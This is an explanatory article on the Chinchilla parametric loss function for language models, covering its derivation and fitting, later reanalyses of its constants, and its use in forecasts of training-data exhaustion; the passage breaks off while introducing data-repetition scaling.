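# The Chinchilla parametric loss function and its use in AI forecasting

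## The formula and the training runs behind it

The Chinchilla parametric loss function is a formula that predicts how well a language model will perform at its training task from two numbers: the size of the model and the amount of text in its training. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, introduced it at the AI laboratory DeepMind. The name comes from Chinchilla, the model they built to test their conclusions. The formula is

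$$L(N,D) = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

where L is the predicted loss, N the model's size and D the amount of text. The other five symbols are constants, which the team estimated from several hundred training runs. Forecasters later used the formula to estimate how much data and computing power future models will need, and some went on from there to dates for economically transformative AI.

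### Parameters, tokens, loss and compute

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token in a text. A token is a word or part of a word, and averages roughly three-quarters of a word. The model's behaviour depends on its parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets. N is the number of parameters, and D is the number of tokens used to train the model. The loss, L, is the average negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. It is measured in nats, and lower is better. At a loss of 2 nats, the geometric mean of those probabilities is about 13.5 percent.

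Training compute, C, is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP, for floating-point operations) that training takes. A common approximation is C = 6ND. For each token, each parameter requires two operations, one multiplication and one addition, when the model makes its prediction, and about four more to calculate how to adjust the parameters. Hoffmann and colleagues also counted the operations layer by layer for models of 73 million to 6.8 billion parameters, and their count stayed within 10 percent of 6ND.

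The two fractions in the formula are power laws, because N and D are each raised to a fixed power. Multiplying N or D by a given factor therefore multiplies its fraction by a fixed factor, whatever the starting value. With the DeepMind team's exponent for model size, 0.34, doubling N multiplies A/N^α by 0.79, whether the model has a million parameters or a trillion. A power law is a straight line on a graph with logarithmic scales on both axes, which makes it tempting to extrapolate. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a survey of deep learning theory, treats such laws as local empirical models, since the slope can differ from one experimental regime to another.

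### The question and the runs

Because C is about 6ND, doubling a model's size with a fixed amount of compute halves the number of tokens it can be trained on. Hoffmann and colleagues asked which split between size and tokens gives the lowest loss. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) had already concluded in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* that the best model size grows as C^0.73, so most of any extra compute should go into a bigger model. Pearce and Song (2024) later concluded in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* that much of the gap between this result and Hoffmann's arose because Kaplan's team used small models and left the parameters that encode the vocabulary out of their count.

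Until 2022, developers scaled up language models mostly by adding parameters. GPT-3 had 175 billion, DeepMind's Gopher 280 billion and Megatron-Turing NLG 530 billion, but all three were trained on about 300 billion tokens or slightly fewer.

The DeepMind team reported training over 400 models, with 70 million to 16 billion parameters, on 5 to 500 billion tokens. Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues point out in *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) that the smallest model listed in the Chinchilla paper has 44 million parameters. The text came from MassiveText, DeepMind's collection of web pages, books, news and code, and every run ended before completing one pass through it. Because the models always trained on new text, the team could use the training loss as an estimate of the loss on unseen text. The runs therefore provide no evidence about training on the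 same text several times.

The team matched the learning rate schedule to the length of each run. The learning rate controls how large each adjustment to the parameters is, and it normally shrinks over the course of training. If the schedule for shrinking it is more than about 25 percent longer than the run, the final loss is noticeably worse. A model stopped halfway through a long schedule therefore looks worse than one whose schedule was set for that shorter run. Chance had little effect on the results. Five models of 1.1 billion parameters, each trained on a different random subset of the data, ended with an average loss of 2.488 and a standard deviation of 0.0026.

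*Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* estimates the best split of compute between model size (N) and training tokens (D) in three ways. Approach 1 trained each model size for four different lengths, found the run with the lowest loss at each of 1,500 levels of compute, and fitted a power law to those runs. Approach 2 fixed nine compute budgets, varied the model size within each, fitted a parabola to the losses at each budget, and fitted a power law to the nine minima. Approach 3 pooled the final losses from both sets of runs and fitted the five-constant formula to them. Only Approach 3 predicts the loss for any combination of N and D, including badly balanced ones, which makes it the useful one for forecasting.

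### Where the three terms come from

The paper's appendix derives the formula from a decomposition of the loss that involves three predictors. Write f* for the best predictor possible, with no limit on its form. Write f_N for the best transformer with N parameters (the transformer is the standard design for language models). And write f_{N,D} for what a real training run produces: a transformer with N parameters after one pass over D tokens and a finite number of adjustments. Then

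$$L(f_{N,D}) = L(f^*) + \big(L(f_N) - L(f^*)\big) + \big(L(f_{N,D}) - L(f_N)\big)$$

This holds because the intermediate terms cancel. L(f*) is the entropy of the text, the uncertainty about the next token that remains even for a perfect predictor, and it becomes E, the irreducible loss. The difference in loss between f_N and f* comes from the model's finite size and becomes A/N^α. The difference in loss between f_{N,D} and f_N comes from finite data and a finite number of training steps and becomes B/D^β.

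The argument so far doesn't imply that the last two terms are power laws. Hoffmann and colleagues took that form from related theory. Theorists expect the error from limited size to fall as 1/N^½ in networks of only two layers. For step-by-step optimisation of the kind used in training, the error can in theory fall no faster than 1/D^½. Transformers have many more than two layers, so the team kept the power-law form but fitted the exponents to the training runs, getting 0.34 for N and 0.28 for D, both well below one half. E is also fitted. It represents the loss at infinite size and infinite data, so reading it as the entropy of text assumes that both power laws continue to hold indefinitely beyond the range of the runs.

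The shakiest step is writing the loss as a sum of separate size and data terms. The last bracket in the decomposition compares a trained model with the best model of the same size, so it still depends on N. The paper drops N because, it argues, convergence rates of this kind should not depend on the number of dimensions, which is plausible but still an assumption. Dropping N means that, under the published constants, going from 300 billion to 600 billion tokens lowers the loss by 0.044 nats whatever the model's size.

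Any formula that adds a function of N to a function of D has a mixed derivative ∂²L/∂N∂D of exactly zero, which can be checked against training runs. In *Skaling*, Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026) estimated that derivative from a large grid of runs and found it non-zero throughout and mostly negative, which means that extra data usually helps a large model more than a small one. The additive formula still fitted well in the middle of the grid, but its errors grew to several percent at the corners, where models were very large or very small for their data. *Deriving Scaling Laws for OpenEuroLLM Models* (2026) reports the same pattern on separate runs, so the additive formula looks like a decent approximation only when model size and data are reasonably balanced.

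### How the fit works

For each run, the team had the model size, token count and final loss. Any candidate set of five constants gives a predicted loss for that run, and the error, r, is the logarithm of the predicted loss minus the logarithm of the measured loss. Taking logarithms makes the errors relative, so a 1 percent error counts the same at a loss of 4 as at a loss of 2.

Ordinary curve-fitting would square these errors and add them up, which lets a handful of bad runs drag the whole curve towards them. The team used the Huber loss instead (an unrelated use of the word "loss"):

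$$\text{Huber}_\delta(r) = \begin{cases} r^2/2 & \text{if } |r| \le \delta \\ \delta\,(|r| - \delta/2) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The Huber loss grows with the square of small errors but only in proportion to large ones. With δ = 0.001, the switch happens at an error of 0.1%, about the spread among the five repeat runs of the 1.1-billion-parameter model. This value was chosen by experiment. A larger δ made the fit follow the small runs too closely and predict held-out larger runs badly, while a smaller δ did not change the predictions.

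The program searches over the logarithms of A, B and E, which guarantees that all three stay positive. In those terms the predicted log loss is

$$\log \hat{L} = \log\!\left(e^{\log A - \alpha \log N} + e^{\log B - \beta \log D} + e^{\log E}\right)$$

a function known as log-sum-exp. Czech, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2*, explain its appeal: the terms can span many orders of magnitude, which makes a direct search numerically awkward, and working with logarithms eases the trouble.

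The search uses L-BFGS, a standard algorithm that starts from a guess and adjusts it until it can find no lower total error. Because this method can stop at a local minimum, the team ran it from every point on a grid, with five starting values each for α, β and log E and six each for log A and log B (4,500 starting points in all), and kept the best result. *Ambiguous Fits* (2026) describes the same recipe as widely used, and *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) calls the result "the quintessential loss model for LLMs". In particle physics, *How to scale your HEP ML models* (2026) treats the additive form as the canonical one.

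The published result was

$$L(N,D) = 1.69 + \frac{406.4}{N^{0.34}} + \frac{410.7}{D^{0.28}}$$

These constants are rounded. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, found more digits in comments in the original paper's source file: E = 1.6934, α = 0.3392 and β = 0.2849. The rounding shifts the best model size for Gopher's compute budget by several billion parameters.

### The compute-optimal split

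Given the formula, finding the best split is a school calculus problem. Fix C, write D as C/(6N), and the loss depends on N alone:

$$L(N) = E + A N^{-\alpha} + B\left(\frac{6N}{C}\right)^{\beta}$$

A larger N shrinks the size term and, by leaving less compute for text, swells the data term. Setting the derivative to zero and multiplying through by N gives the balance condition

$$\frac{\alpha A}{N^{\alpha}} = \frac{\beta B}{D^{\beta}}$$

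At the optimum, then, a one percent increase in N buys exactly as much as a one percent increase in D. Putting D = C/(6N) back in and solving gives

$$N_{opt} = G\left(\frac{C}{6}\right)^{a}, \qquad D_{opt} = \frac{1}{G}\left(\frac{C}{6}\right)^{b}$$

$$a = \frac{\beta}{\alpha+\beta}, \qquad b = \frac{\alpha}{\alpha+\beta}, \qquad G = \left(\frac{\alpha A}{\beta B}\right)^{1/(\alpha+\beta)}$$

The exponent a, which governs model size, has the data exponent β in its numerator, while b, which governs data, has the model-size exponent α. A term with a smaller exponent shrinks more slowly, so its input has to grow faster to keep the two terms in balance. With the published constants, a is 0.45 and b is 0.55, so data should grow somewhat faster than model size. If α and β were equal, both would grow as the square root of compute, and the number of tokens per parameter would stay the same at every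 scale.

The same algebra shows how fast the loss falls when a developer always splits compute in this way. Since N_opt grows as C^(β/(α+β)), the size term A/N^α falls as C to the power −αβ/(α+β). D_opt grows as C^(α/(α+β)), so the data term falls at the same rate, and so does their sum:

$$L_{opt} - E \;\propto\; C^{-\alpha\beta/(\alpha+\beta)}$$

L minus E is the reducible loss, the part that more parameters or more data can remove. With the published constants, its exponent in compute is about 0.154, so ten times the compute removes about 30 percent of the reducible loss, and halving the reducible loss takes roughly ninety times the compute. *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026) stresses that this exponent applies only to the reducible part. A power law with no floor, fitted to the whole loss, has an exponent of about 0.05, and anyone who confuses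 the two will badly misjudge how much extra compute lowers the loss.

### Gopher and Chinchilla

The published constants can be put to work on DeepMind's two large models.

| Model | Parameters | Tokens | E | Size term | Data term | Predicted loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 1.69 | 0.052 | 0.251 | 1.993 |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 1.69 | 0.083 | 0.163 | 1.937 |

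Under the formula, most of Gopher's reducible loss comes from too little training text. Chinchilla is a quarter of the size, so its size term is 0.031 nats higher, but its data term is 0.088 nats lower. "Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models" treats the two compute budgets as equal, although the 6ND rule gives 5.0 × 10²³ FLOP for Gopher and 5.9 × 10²³ for Chinchilla. The difference matters little, because a 70-billion-parameter model trained with Gopher's budget would still have a lower predicted loss than Gopher, at 1.944.

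Chinchilla beat Gopher on nearly every test DeepMind tried, scoring 67.6 percent to Gopher's 60.0 on MMLU, a broad set of exam questions. This is good evidence that Gopher was too big for its data, but much weaker evidence for the five constants, because Hoffmann and colleagues had only these two comparable runs at large scale and Chinchilla also had a better optimiser.

Comparing two models cannot locate the optimum, because loss changes little near it. At 5.76 × 10²³ FLOP, the paper's figure for Gopher's budget, the formula with its published constants predicts the lowest loss, 1.931, for a model with 32 billion parameters trained on 3.0 trillion tokens. For a 70-billion-parameter model on the same budget, it predicts 1.938. More than doubling the model size raises the predicted loss by only 0.007 nats, so small errors in the fitted constants can greatly change the recommended size.

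### The odd one out

Something of the kind was already visible in 2022.

| Approach | Exponent a | 10th to 90th percentile | Best size for Gopher's compute | Tokens for an optimal 1-trillion-parameter model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.488–0.502 | 67 billion | 21.2 trillion |
| 2 | 0.49 | 0.462–0.534 | slightly below 67 billion | 26.5 trillion |
| 3 | 0.46 | 0.454–0.455 | 40 billion | 94.1 trillion |

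(The 40 billion comes from the unrounded constants. Anyone who redoes the sum with the rounded ones gets the 32 billion above.)

"Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models" describes the three sets of predictions as comparable, which is reasonable for the exponents. But the predictions diverge as models get larger. For a model with a trillion parameters, the amount of training text predicted by Approach 3 is more than four times the amount predicted by Approach 1. The range reported for Approach 3's parameter exponent is also strangely narrow, excluding the estimates from the other two approaches and even Approach 3's own printed estimate of 0.46.

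The original fit gave smaller optimal models than the other approaches mainly because the optimiser had stopped before it reached the best fit, as Besiroglu and colleagues established in 2024. Their refitted constants give an exponent of 0.51. Hoffmann and colleagues had offered a different, reasonable explanation. The formula fitted the low-compute runs less well, and the Huber loss gave those runs less weight as outliers, so the high-compute runs dominated the fit. They had also noticed that the best model size grows a little more slowly at high compute than a straight power law implies, so a fit dominated by those runs would give smaller optimal models. For Chinchilla itself they chose 70 billion parameters, the top of the range between the approaches, citing the size of their dataset and computational efficiency.

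## Reanalyses of the fit and tests of its predictions

DeepMind did not publish a table of the losses from its training runs, so redoing Approach 3 meant recovering them from the paper's figures. Besiroglu and colleagues at Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies trends in AI, did this in 2024. Their constants describe the runs better than DeepMind's do, but it is harder to establish whether any fit of this formula can predict much larger runs.

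### Recovering the runs from a figure

The figure is a scatter plot with one dot per run. A dot's position gives the model's size and training compute, which together determine the number of tokens, and its colour gives the final loss. The file stores the plot as vector graphics, a list of shapes with coordinates and colours, so a script could read the values directly. The team recovered data for 245 of the 400 or more runs.

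The readings are slightly imprecise. The model-size axis has no tick marks, so the team assumed that each label was centred on its value. The colour scale has only 256 shades, spread logarithmically over losses from 2 to 5, which limits accuracy to about 0.01 nats. Each shade covers about 0.36 percent of the loss, whereas the Huber loss used in the fit stops squaring errors above 0.1 percent. The reconstruction is therefore coarse by the standards of the fitting method, and a sceptic could reasonably have blamed the digitising for any disagreement with DeepMind's constants.

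Five runs that used about 10¹⁹ FLOP and fewer than 0.4 tokens per parameter had losses up to 70 percent higher than those of models with similar compute. Besiroglu's team could not explain these losses and excluded the five runs from the main fit, leaving 240. The exclusion affects the results, but it is defensible because Videau and colleagues later found that the additive formula is inaccurate for models that are very large for their data.

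### The refitted constants

The team minimised the same Huber loss from the same grid of starting points, and let the optimiser run until it converged.

| Constant | Original fit, unrounded | Refit to 240 runs | Refit with the five odd runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| E | 1.6934 | 1.8172 (0.03) | 1.89 (0.04) |
| A | 406.4 | 482.01 (124.58) | 463.3 (145.0) |
| B | 410.7 | 2085.43 (1293.23) | 12,530 (61,650) |
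| α | 0.3392 | 0.3478 (0.02) | 0.345 (0.018) |
| β | 0.2849 | 0.3658 (0.02) | 0.452 (0.054) |

The standard errors in brackets come from bootstrapping. The team drew 4,000 random samples of 240 runs from the same 240 runs, allowing repeats, then refitted the formula to each sample and measured how much the constants varied.

Tested individually, only E and β differ significantly from their original values. The refitted B is about five times the original, but its standard error is more than half its value. Over the range of the runs, a larger B can offset a larger β. At 100 billion tokens, the irreducible loss and the data term add up to 2.01 nats with the refitted constants and 2.00 with the unrounded original ones. At 10 trillion tokens, well beyond the runs, the totals are 1.85 and 1.77.

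Besiroglu and colleagues compared the overall fits by turning the Huber loss into a probability distribution for the errors and calculating how probable the 240 measured losses were under each set of constants. The log-likelihood, for which higher is better, was 562 for the rounded constants printed in the paper, 838 for the unrounded ones and 880 for the refit. The refit would be expected to score somewhat higher because the team chose its constants to fit these runs. A likelihood ratio test accounts for that and still gives a p-value of about 10⁻¹⁶ against the unrounded constants. That value shouldn't be taken literally, because the test assumes that the formula has exactly the right shape, but the refit clearly describes the recovered runs better. The gap is similar when the five odd runs are put back.

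### Rounding and early stopping

Most of the error in the fit comes from rounding. The body of the paper gives β as 0.28 instead of the full 0.2849, and anyone who copied the constants from there copied the error too. Because D is raised to the power β, the small difference has a large effect. At 100 billion tokens, D^0.0049 is about 1.13, so the rounded exponent inflates the data term by 13 percent, from 0.302 to 0.342 nats. This 0.04-nat increase is about fifteen times the standard deviation among DeepMind's five repeat runs.

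The second mistake was in the optimisation, where DeepMind's program averaged the Huber losses over the runs instead of summing them. Averaging leaves the minimum in the same place but divides the gradient by the number of runs, here several hundred. Optimisers like L-BFGS stop when the gradient or the latest improvement falls below a preset threshold, so the program stopped well before reaching the minimum. Sebastian Borgeaud, a lead author of the Chinchilla paper, confirmed this after the first version of the reanalysis appeared.

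Using the unrounded constants removes most of the visible misfit, but early stopping has a larger effect on extrapolation than on the fit. The unrounded constants give an exponent of 0.456 for the growth of model size with compute, and the refitted ones give 0.513. These exponents are hard to tell apart within the range of the runs, but the difference in predicted model size compounds with every further factor of ten in compute.

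### The implausibly narrow interval

Early stopping also explains the strangely narrow interval of 0.454 to 0.455 that Hoffmann and colleagues reported for this exponent, a. They had bootstrapped too, refitting the formula to 100 random samples that each contained 80 percent of the runs. A working bootstrap measures uncertainty by how much the fitted constants vary between samples. Their optimiser stopped before the constants had moved far from their starting values on any sample, so the refits agreed closely for reasons that had little to do with the data.

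Besiroglu and colleagues had suspected something like this from the width of DeepMind's interval alone. They estimated a standard error of 0.018 for a, which gives an 80 percent interval about 0.05 wide, fifty times as wide as DeepMind's. Standard errors shrink with the square root of the number of runs, so an interval as narrow as DeepMind's would require about 2,500 times as many runs, or roughly 600,000.

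Sun and Xiao (2026), in *Automated High-Precision Extraction and Forensic Verification of Data-Bearing Vector Figures*, addressed the concern about digitising by writing a program that recovers data from vector graphics at close to the precision stored in the file. They used it to extract 115 runs from a plot of DeepMind's isoFLOP experiments (sets of runs with equal compute). That plot shows loss on an ordinary axis, so they didn't have to infer it from colour. Their interval for a was about 0.045 wide, centred near 0.50. They also reproduced the narrow interval by starting each bootstrap refit from the finished fit to the full data, a common shortcut that likewise keeps the constants from moving. Their result is good confirmation of the interval's width, though it still relies on DeepMind's training runs.

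### The best model for Gopher's budget

The practical effect shows up when each set of constants goes into the closed-form solution for the compute-optimal split at 5.76 × 10²³ FLOP.

| Constants | Parameters | Tokens | Tokens per parameter | Predicted loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published, rounded | 32 billion | 3.0 trillion | 93 | 1.931 |
| Unrounded | 40 billion | 2.4 trillion | 59 | 1.918 |
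| Refitted | 72 billion | 1.3 trillion | 18 | 1.974 |

The refit nearly reproduces the real Chinchilla, with its 70 billion parameters and 20 tokens for each.

This match depends on leaving out the five outlying runs. With them included, the refitted constants put the optimum at about 120 billion parameters and 0.8 trillion tokens. The appendix to the reanalysis lists a as 0.512 in that case, almost the same as before, but the α and β printed beside it imply 0.57. The evidence that DeepMind's constants fit badly holds with or without those runs.

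Under the refitted formula, choosing the wrong model size also raises the loss only slightly. A 40-billion-parameter model trained with the same compute would end only 0.003 nats above the optimum, equivalent to wasting about 11 percent of the compute. The changes to the irreducible loss and to how quickly the reducible loss falls matter more for forecasting. The refit puts the irreducible loss 0.12 nats higher than the unrounded constants do, so less of the remaining loss can be removed. However, the reducible loss falls faster with compute. Halving it takes about 49 times the compute, compared with about 90 times under the published constants.

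Besiroglu and colleagues reported that, at compute budgets of 10²⁶ FLOP and above, their fit is consistent with an optimal ratio anywhere from 4 to 40 tokens per parameter. For a fixed budget, the largest model size in that range is more than three times the smallest.

### How much of the result is robust

The refit's agreement with Approaches 1 and 2 is weaker support than it first appears, because Approach 2 can itself misestimate the optimum. Czech and colleagues showed that fitting a parabola to a loss curve that is not quite a parabola shifts the estimated optimum. With Chinchilla's published exponents, the shift is at most about 5 percent when the tested model sizes are centred on the true optimum, but it can be much larger when they are off-centre or the exponents are very unequal. Using DeepMind's data, they estimated that following Approach 2 at Chinchilla's budget would waste 38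 percent of the compute, or 12.5 percent after they filtered out unsuitable runs.

The rule of about 20 tokens per parameter has held up better. Schaeffer and colleagues found that the parameter counts in the Chinchilla paper do not match the model designs listed beside them. A standard formula gives counts that differ from the reported ones for all 50 models, by 7.4 percent on average and 15.2 percent at most. A variant that assigns more parameters to the attention layers matches the reported counts for 44 models. The team used Epoch AI's code to refit the loss formula with each version of the counts, and none of the five constants changed significantly. The best ratio of tokens to parameters stayed near 20, falling by about 0.6 to 1.2 with each tenfold increase in compute.

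They then deliberately altered the parameter counts. Multiplying every count by the same factor changes A and the optimal ratio of tokens to parameters, but the ratio still stays flat as compute grows. Random noise mostly widens the error bars. Adding or subtracting the same number of parameters for every model affects the fit more, because it distorts the counts of small models proportionally far more than those of large ones. This error is realistic, since researchers differ over whether to count the parameters that encode the vocabulary. Shifts of up to 40 million parameters in either direction gave values of α from 0.199 to 0.481 and of E from 1.565 to 1.897. With α at the bottom of that range and β at its refitted value, the optimal number of tokens per parameter would halve with every tenfold increase in compute.

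Schaeffer and colleagues conclude that practitioners can rely on Chinchilla's guidance. That seems right for splitting a training budget at scales near the original runs. Their study provides much less evidence on whether the formula correctly predicts the loss itself at larger scales, and the changes in E are a reason for caution about those predictions.

### Extrapolating beyond the runs

Forecasters often need to estimate the compute required to reach a target loss, which is hard to extrapolate because small differences in predicted loss correspond to large differences in compute. Under the refitted formula, the reducible loss at Gopher's compute budget is only 0.157 nats, and ten times the compute lowers it by about 0.05 nats. Near this budget, two fits whose predicted losses differ by 0.05 nats therefore give compute estimates that differ by a factor of about ten.

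*Ambiguous Fits* measured this problem on four datasets: 123 of DeepMind's runs in Epoch AI's reconstruction, 133 runs from Meta's Llama 3, 149 from Apple and 81 from Delphi, an open suite of models. For each dataset, Bruno Mlodozeniec and Spencer Frei first ran Approach 3 from 3,125 starting points and recorded the error of the best fit. They then searched the sets of constants with an equal or lower error for those that predicted the highest and lowest loss at 300 times the dataset's largest training compute, with 20 tokens per parameter. The compute needed to reach the same loss differed between the two extremes by a factor of 14 to 146, depending on the dataset. The true ranges are at least this wide, because the search may have missed more extreme fits.

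Three hundred times the compute of the largest run in DeepMind's fit is 9 × 10²³ FLOP, only about one and a half times Gopher's budget. This ambiguity therefore already applies at the scale of Chinchilla, which is several model generations old.

Some of this ambiguity comes from poor optimisation, however. Mlodozeniec and Frei also built a slower search that can prove how close a fit is to the best possible one. It divides the possible constants into boxes, calculates the lowest error that any fit inside each box could have, and discards boxes that cannot beat the best fit found so far. By this measure, the standard fits had errors between 2 and 180 percent above the minimum. More alternative sets of constants can match a worse fit, which widens the range. The paper also defines its objective as an average and runs the optimiser with its default settings, a combination close to the one that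 stopped DeepMind's fit early. The factors of 14 to 146 are best read as measuring the ambiguity in common practice, and a properly converged fit should leave less.

Better optimisation may not remove the problem. Mlodozeniec and Frei built an artificial dataset on which two fits within 1 percent of the lowest possible error differed 75-fold in the compute they implied at 300 times the training range. They designed the dataset to be ambiguous, with ten noisy points and a bend in the underlying curve, so the result shows that such disagreement is possible but not how common it is. Delphi's developers, by contrast, trained seven larger models, up to 10²³ FLOP, to check their predictions and reported that their scaling laws held about 300 times beyond the fitted range.

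*Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* reports the most direct test of Approach 3 on larger runs. Chuning Li and Chris Maddison trained language models of up to 2 billion parameters, fitted the Chinchilla formula to the runs that used less compute with Epoch AI's corrected method, and predicted the losses of the runs that used more. They compared the formula with their own model, the Noisy Quadratic System (NQS), which treats training as a simplified optimisation problem with random noise and has up to eight adjustable constants. The table gives the average Huber loss in units of 10⁻⁵, which at these settings is close to the average percentage error in the predicted loss. The gap is the compute of the largest test run divided by that of the largest fitted run.

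| Models | Gap | Chinchilla formula, fitted runs | Chinchilla formula, larger runs | NQS, fitted runs | NQS, larger runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-like | 6 | 0.7 | 3.7 | 2.5 | 2.9 |
| Pythia-like | 64 | 1.0 | 5.6 | 3.0 | 2.6 |
| Pythia-like | 1,024 | 0.8 | 9.0 | 2.8 | 2.5 |

The Chinchilla formula describes the runs it was fitted to better than NQS does but predicts the larger runs less accurately, so a close fit to existing runs is poor evidence for a forecast. On the Pythia-like models, the two methods performed similarly up to a gap of about 20, but the Chinchilla formula was much less accurate by a gap of 100. An error of 9 percent is large in this setting because, at a loss of 2 nats, it equals 0.18 nats, which is more than all the reducible loss left at Gopher's budget.

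These were very small experiments, and the exact errors probably don't carry over to large models. For the widest gap, the formula was fitted only to runs of up to 6 × 10¹⁶ FLOP, a hundredth of the smallest budget in DeepMind's isoFLOP experiments, and the models had a vocabulary of 3,000 tokens. But Li and Maddison found the same pattern in DeepMind's data. The formula described the isoFLOP runs well when fitted to all of them, but it predicted held-out losses noticeably worse when fitted only to runs with smaller compute budgets, with a 50-fold gap to the largest. Gopher's compute budget was about 190 times that of the largest isoFLOP run.

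## Forecasts of data and compute needs

In July 2022, four months after the Chinchilla paper, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist published *chinchilla's wild implications* on LessWrong, a discussion forum popular with AI researchers. The post applied the formula, with its published constants, to well-known models and concluded that developers had kept making models larger when they were limited mainly by a lack of training text.

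### Text as the bottleneck

PaLM, Google's largest language model at the time, had 540 billion parameters and was trained on 780 billion tokens. With the published constants, its size term is 0.042 nats and its data term is 0.192. Making PaLM infinitely large without adding data would therefore have left more than four fifths of its reducible loss. The optimal use of PaLM's compute would have been to train a model of about 63 billion parameters on 6.7 trillion tokens. nostalgebraist estimated that about 3.2 trillion tokens of text were then available, less than half of what that model would have needed.

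According to the post, Chinchilla has a lower loss than a model of any size trained on Gopher's data. This can be checked by comparing Chinchilla's predicted loss with that of an infinitely large model trained on Gopher's 300 billion tokens. The size term is zero for such a model, so its predicted loss is E + B/D^β, where D is 300 billion.

| Constants | Chinchilla's loss | Infinite model on Gopher's data | Optimal tokens for PaLM's compute |
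|---|---|---|---|
| Published, rounded | 1.937 | 1.941 | 6.7 trillion |
| Unrounded | 1.921 | 1.914 | 5.3 trillion |
| Refitted | 1.974 | 1.949 | 2.7 trillion |

The claim holds only with the rounded constants, and by just 0.004 nats. Restoring the missing digits of β is enough to reverse it.

The practical lesson holds up better with the refitted constants. A model restricted to Gopher's data would need about 2.2 trillion parameters to match Chinchilla, and nearly seven times Chinchilla's training compute. PaLM still had too little text, since the optimum for its compute budget is 2.7 trillion tokens, three and a half times what it had. But that is less than the 3.2 trillion tokens nostalgebraist thought were available, so the faulty constants were the source of the stronger conclusion that text had already run out for a budget like PaLM's.

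### How much text there is

*Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Sevilla and colleagues, 2022) forecast for Epoch AI when developers would run out of text to train on. It estimated the stock of text and projected the size of training sets in two ways, from the historical trend and from the compute that developers were likely to have. The only part of Chinchilla used in the compute projection was the rule that optimal data grows with the square root of compute, so the errors in the loss function's five constants did not affect it.

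"Will we run out of data?" (Villalobos et al., 2022) estimated the stock of high-quality text (books, papers, news, code and filtered web pages) at about 9 trillion words, with a range of 4.6 to 17 trillion. It projected the growth of training datasets in two ways, one based on past growth and the other on future compute and the Chinchilla scaling laws. Under both projections, developers would exhaust the high-quality text around 2024, and almost certainly before 2027. Lower-quality text would last until sometime between 2030 and 2050.

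The category of "high-quality" text turned out to be loosely defined. By 2024 Meta had trained Llama 3 on 15 trillion tokens, or roughly 11 trillion words, which was already more than the central estimate of the whole high-quality stock. In the 2024 revision of the paper, Villalobos and colleagues moved the projected exhaustion date later. Fortune (2024) attributed the change partly to new techniques that let developers get more out of their existing data. In its summary of the revision, Epoch AI estimates the effective stock of public human text at about 300 trillion tokens, with a 90 percent interval of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion, and projects that developers will use all of it between 2026 and 2032, with a median of 2028.

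A tenfold uncertainty in the stock produces only a narrow range of dates because demand grows quickly. Training compute has grown about fourfold a year since 2010, according to Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, published in September 2025. Under the square-root rule, the optimal amount of data therefore doubles every year, so a stock ten times larger lasts only about 3.3 years longer. New sources of data would help only briefly for the same reason. Villalobos and colleagues estimated that private social media posts and messages could bring the raw total to 3 quadrillion tokens, which would delay the bottleneck by about a year and a half. Using them would also raise privacy problems.

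The main forecast in the 2024 revision still uses the square-root rule, now fixed at 20 tokens per parameter. If Epoch had used the full parametric loss function, the choice of constants would have mattered considerably.

| Rule for the optimal split | Tokens at 10²⁷ FLOP | Compute at which the optimum reaches 300 trillion tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Published constants, rounded | 178 trillion | 2.6 × 10²⁷ FLOP |
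| Unrounded constants | 137 trillion | 4.2 × 10²⁷ FLOP |
| Refitted constants | 50 trillion | 3.9 × 10²⁸ FLOP |
| 20 tokens per parameter | 58 trillion | 2.7 × 10²⁸ FLOP |

The unrounded constants imply a need for almost three times as much text at 10²⁷ FLOP as the refitted ones, and imply that the stock runs out at about a ninth of the compute. If compute grows fourfold a year, that is about 1.6 years earlier. The error matters, but it is smaller than the uncertainty about the stock itself. The simple rule gives results close to those from the refitted constants because they too imply roughly 20 tokens per parameter at Chinchilla's scale. The refit is also imprecise at 10²⁷ FLOP, where the range of 4 to 40 tokens per parameter that Besiroglu and colleagues considered plausible corresponds to 26 trillion to 82 trillion tokens.

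The full formula, with the refitted constants, appears only in the revision's appendices. In one of them, Villalobos and colleagues consider what happens if developers reach 300 trillion tokens and keep enlarging the model. They found that this could match the improvement from up to 100 times more compute spent optimally, but would require 100 to 1,000 times more compute. They estimated that progress would continue, but more slowly, for another three to six years. The gains are limited because the formula adds separate terms for model size and data. At the optimum, the two terms are nearly equal, so even an infinitely large model removes only about half of the reducible loss.

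*AI in 2030* says that developers could plausibly exhaust general-purpose public text before 2027. It considers them unlikely to run out of training data by 2030, because they can also use images, video and synthetic data (text generated by AI systems). The Living Library's account of the annual AI Index 2026 is less confident, noting that synthetic data has not yet proved a full substitute for human text in pretraining, the initial training on large amounts of text. Epoch's later work, listed on its *AI scaling* page, has concentrated on chips, data centres and the cost of running models. The forecast period has now begun, but leading developers rarely disclose how many tokens they train on, so outsiders cannot easily tell how close they are to the limit.

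### Training on the same text again

All of these dates depend on how often a developer can reuse a text. DeepMind's single-pass runs could not answer that. Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, trained more than 400 models to find out, with 10 million to 9 billion parameters and up to 1,500 epochs. (An epoch is one complete pass through the training text, and has nothing to do with Epoch AI.)

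They kept the Chinchilla formula but replaced D with an effective amount of data, D′. If U is the number of unique tokens and R the number of passes after the first, then

$$D' = U + U R^{*}\left(1 - e^{-R/R^{*}}\right)$$

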